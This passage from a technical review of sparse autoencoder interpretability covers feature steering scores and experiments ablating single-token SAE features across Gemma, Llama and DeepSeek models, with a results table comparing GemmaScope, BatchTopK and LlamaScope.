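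The difference between what activates a feature and what the feature does also matters for steering. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature an input score, for how well its main tokens match the inputs that activate it, and an output score, for how well those tokens match its effect on generated text. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

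Value-like features need a different explanation, because the information they carry doesn't come from the prompt. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a "France" feature might promote other countries in one sentence and other languages in another. The effect on "France" itself could be the same in both sentences.

The ray score can also be low because it gives every token equal weight, however unlikely the token is. Suppose removing a feature lowers one word's logit by 3 in every context and changes 250,000 other logits by about 0.01 each, in an unrelated pattern each time. The squared length of each effect is 3² + 250,000 × 0.01² = 9 + 25 = 34. Only the 9 is shared between contexts, so the ray score is about 9/34 = 0.26, and the feature fails the test even though its one large effect never changes. Weighting tokens by their probability, as Shafran and Geva did in their capacity measure,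 would reduce this problem.

### Features for a single word

The effect of removing a feature can be much more predictable if we look only at the word the feature represents. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to one word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". For the removal experiments, they selected features whose decoder direction was close to only one token's embedding. They subtracted each feature from the model's activations wherever it was active in a sample of web text, and measured the average change in that token's logit.

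They ran this test on 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. In 178 of them, removing single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more than removing other features of similar strength. The way they selected features makes some drop likely, because a direction close to a token's embedding may raise the token's logit directly. To check this, they compared single-token features with the other features closest to the same embedding. Removing the single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine layers tested. But in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, removing the comparison features also lowered the logit by 1.3, compared with 1.9 for the single-token features, so direction alone explains part of the drop there.

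The table gives the results for each model and SAE family. For the last column, Cho and colleagues applied the unembedding directly at the same layer and measured the share of features whose token kept a similar rank after the removal (no worse than about twice its original rank).

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Median change in logit | Token kept a similar rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
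| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.002 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.005 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.006 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.003 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.027 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.374 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.003 | 96% |

The direction of the change is predictable, but its size is usually tiny. A logit drop of 0.005 lowers the odds of a token by about half a percent. These figures are averages over every place a feature was active, so they could include contexts where the logit rose. They are consistent with Hoang and colleagues' results, because one token's logit can reliably fall while the rest of the output changes differently each time.

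The effect depends on the layer. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, the average drop grew from 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.26 in the last quarter. Removals in early layers had less effect on the token's final logit but changed the predictions readable from later layers about seven times as much. Cho and colleagues conclude that early removals disrupt the layers that follow, while late ones change the output directly. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't fit this pattern. Its largest average drop, 1.83, was in layer 1, and by layer 28 the drop was 0.35.

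The effect also depends on the SAE. Cho and colleagues describe LlamaScope features as "locally redundant", because the token nearly always kept a similar rank after the removal. They attribute the contrast with GemmaScope and BatchTopK to how the SAEs were trained. But they tested LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and the other two only on Gemma models, so the contrast could come from the models instead. A stable rank at one layer also doesn't mean the feature is unimportant to the output, since the LlamaScope features in Llama-3.1-8B had the largest median effect of all.

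Comparisons within one model are more informative. Cho and colleagues matched 627 pairs of GemmaScope and BatchTopK features that represented the same token at the same layer of the same Gemma model. Removing the BatchTopK feature generally did more damage. For the token "al" at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the BatchTopK feature lowered the logit by 2.72, while removing the GemmaScope feature lowered it by 0.38. The two SAEs agreed more closely on tokens from code and mathematics than on function words.

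The two families use different activation functions, which determine which features are active. GemmaScope uses JumpReLU. To test whether this explains the gap, Cho and colleagues compared JumpReLU and TopK SAEs with the same number of features at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B. The JumpReLU features did more damage, the reverse of what the first comparison would suggest, so the activation function alone can't be the cause. Other differences in training could still explain the gap, such as the length of the decoder vectors. At the same strength, removing a feature with a longer decoder vector makes a larger change than removing one with a shorter vector, even if both features represent the same word.
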